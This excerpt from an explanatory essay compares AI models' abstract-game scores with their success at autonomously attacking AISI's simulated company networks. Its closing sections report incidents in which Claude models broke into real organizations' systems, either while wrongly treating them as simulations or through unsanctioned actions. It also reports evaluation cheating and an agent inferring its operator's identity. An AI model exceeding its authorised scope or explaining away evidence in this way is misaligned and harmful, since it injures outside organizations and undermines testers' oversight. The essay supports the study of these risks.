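| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts, average of 22 steps | Not completed |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

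GPT-5.5 could sometimes take over a simulated company network, but scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games usually take a person a few minutes. The contrast is even greater with AISI's shorter, self-contained security tasks. AISI estimates that six of these tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt without the limit.

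This contradicts the simplest version of Wolf's argument, that a model bad at the games will be bad at attacking networks. It is weaker evidence about whether GPT-5.5 could model a network that worked in an unfamiliar way. AISI deliberately designed The Last Ones to contain a route for attackers. The network was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. A model that knows the common weaknesses of company networks could try them one by one until something worked.

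GPT-5.5 rarely succeeded in Mask Off, where the flaws were new. This result and the one from The Last Ones would both make sense if GPT-5.5 was good at recognizing known weaknesses in a new network but bad at inferring unknown ones from the network's behavior. Nobody has compared the difficulty of the two, so Mask Off could also just be harder.

### A network with no planted route

AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The range follows many standard security practices, and AISI didn't plant a route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run.

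*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the task and gives the median time and cost. The agent started on a machine with standard security tools and network access, but no login for the company's systems. It was told only to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines. The table compares the results with the same models' scores on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in the minimal official setup.

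| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Solved 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Solved 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Although there were few runs, the success rates must be high. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have less than about a 5% chance of winning all 12 runs (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

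GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on the earlier ranges, so a bigger budget can't explain its success. However, AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The Astra models' methods are more informative than their success. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built and repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. The player in the corridor had to do the same thing on a much smaller scale, and most models missed this step in Mask Off.

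The conditions were favorable to the models in several ways:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the GPT-6.2 Astra it tested was a pre-release version.
- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding.
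- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that should have been out of reach at the start.

The last of these matters most for judging how much of the network the models had to work out. Thesis9 reports that AISI compares the models to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can find their way through a protected network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

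Because the Zero Energy range had no defenders, a clumsy experiment there used up only time and tokens, unlike one in ARC-AGI-3. On a real network, it might alert a security team. The range can show that an agent eventually understands enough of the network to control it, but not that the agent learns as efficiently as Astra did in the games.

An agent can also succeed on a cyber range because of faults in the test. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. This is a reason to check how an agent succeeded before treating its success as evidence of understanding, and the published description of the models' experiments helps with that check.

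### Why the spring scores disagreed

Prior knowledge is an obvious explanation for GPT-5.5 doing much better in networks than in games. The internet is full of manuals for network software and descriptions of past attacks, whereas ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately left out anything a player could have learned online. GPT-5.5's training had covered most of the mechanisms relevant to the ranges, so the model mainly had to discover which ones applied.

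OpenAI tested whether the newer GPT-6 Astra was remembering particular flaws, the most extreme form of this explanation. In OpenAI's *path to astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI made a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did far better than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

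Remembered flaws therefore can't explain Astra's lead. But all the flaws were in the same piece of browser software, which Astra surely knew well. The retest shows that Astra can go beyond what it has read about a familiar system, but it doesn't show whether Astra could do the same in a system it knew nothing about.

Tools and memory probably explain at least as much of GPT-5.5's results. In the ranges, an agent can run commands and write programs, and AISI gave it up to 100 million tokens. The official ARC-AGI-3 setup gave GPT-5.5 no tools and little memory. The model did far better in Rodionov's harness, which supplied both, even after accounting for the public games being easier.

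The scoring rules added to the gap, because a model that learns slowly can do well on a range and still score almost nothing in the games. ARC-AGI-3 penalizes extra actions and cuts slow players off, whereas AISI counted an attack as complete no matter how many commands it took. AISI also found that models kept completing more steps of The Last Ones as they used more tokens, up to the limit.

None of this explains why Sol failed on Zero Energy and Astra succeeded. Both models had the same kind of access to the network, and Sol, released only in July, must also have known the common software well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar difference between the two models on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks from start to finish.

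| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Astra may be generally better at working out how unfamiliar systems behave, which would raise its scores on both games and networks. OpenAI may also have trained it more on security tasks, which would help only with networks. Astra's lead over Sol in invented physics suggests a general improvement, since security training should help little there. Both explanations may be true, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without details of Astra's training.

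### Do game scores predict cyber scores?

Epoch AI combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index called the Cyber-ECI. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

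The index doesn't include ARC-AGI scores, so it doesn't directly measure how the two abilities are related. But it confirms that GPT-5.5's success on The Last Ones was not due to chance. The model was ahead of the trend in cybersecurity while it could hardly play the games in the official setup.

CyScenarioBench allows a small direct comparison because three models have scores on both tests. The result for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from Epoch AI, which confirmed with Irregular that scores from different companies are comparable.

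| Model | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private, official minimal setup | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 59% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, but this means very little because that is also their order of release, and any two abilities that improve over time would give the same ranking. The gains also differ in size. From Opus 4.8 to Astra, the game score rose about 42-fold and the cyber score 3.6-fold.

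To find out whether game scores predict anything specific about cybersecurity, one would have to remove the effect of general progress. The standard way to do this is a partial correlation:

r(g, c | a) = (r(g, c) − r(g, a) × r(c, a)) / √((1 − r(g, a)²)(1 − r(c, a)²))

Here g is the game score, c is the cyber score, a is a measure of general ability, and r is the correlation between two of them. Suppose game and cyber scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. If they had nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.81 and the partial correlation would be zero. If their correlation were 0.9 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.47, and game scores would help predict cyber scores even after accounting for general ability.

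This calculation needs many more than three models, with scores that are spread out. In spring 2026, the game scores were all so close to zero that they could hardly have predicted anything, and by November the leading models were all close to 100% with the Provider Adapter. Their scores still differ with the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. AISI expects to test other companies' models, and comparing these two on Zero Energy would be useful. If game scores predict cyber ability, Fable should do much better on the range than Argon.

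For now, a low ARC-AGI-3 score is a bad reason to think that a model is harmless in a computer network. GPT-5.5, for example, scores low but is clearly not harmless there. A high score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, since it mostly indicates general capability. Direct cyber tests measure the danger much better.

### Real networks mistaken for simulations

An agent can understand a network well enough to break into it and still be wrong about whether it is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

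Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) covers the first three cases, which involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. The models treated the outside systems as part of the test. They got in through common weaknesses, such as weak passwords, so the break-ins didn't require much understanding of how those systems worked. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

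It was reasonable for the models to start out believing what the testers had told them. Anthropic's criticism is that they discounted evidence to the contrary. Bayes' rule shows how much that evidence should have mattered:

odds that the system is real = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × ...

Each L is how many times more likely an observation is on a real system than on a simulated one. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a system is real, then sees three independent signs that are each five times more likely on a real system. The probability that the system is real rises from 1% to 5%, then 20%, then 56%. A model that explains away each sign as a realistic detail of the simulation is in effect setting every L to 1, so its belief never changes.

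This is partly excusable, because designers try to make simulated companies look real, so a convincing website or a plausible employee name is only weak evidence that a system is real. But a model should stop even if there is only a 5% chance that the system is real, because breaking into a real company does serious harm and pausing a test does very little.

The incidents can't be explained purely as failures of world modeling. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two problems with the models' behavior: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning distorts what a model believes about its situation, but a model willing to take harmful actions might correctly judge that the system could be real and attack it anyway.

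Success was also unlikely to correct the false belief, just as winning a level of ka59 didn't correct Opus 4.7's theory about clicks. A weak password works equally well on a real system and a simulated one, so the models couldn't tell from getting in which one they had entered. They would have had to look for evidence that distinguished the two, such as whether the system had a history outside the test, and such evidence was irrelevant to the goal they had been given.

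Agents can sometimes notice such evidence. AISI reported in April that an open-source agent, OpenClaw, had worked out from inside a closed test environment which organization was running it. The agent also inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these four. Most of those sessions presumably had no internet access, so the search doesn't show how often a model would make the same mistake given the opportunity.

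In a separate incident at AISI, where the testers made a different kind of mistake, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, so it is less likely that the model acted because it falsely believed it was cut off from the outside world.
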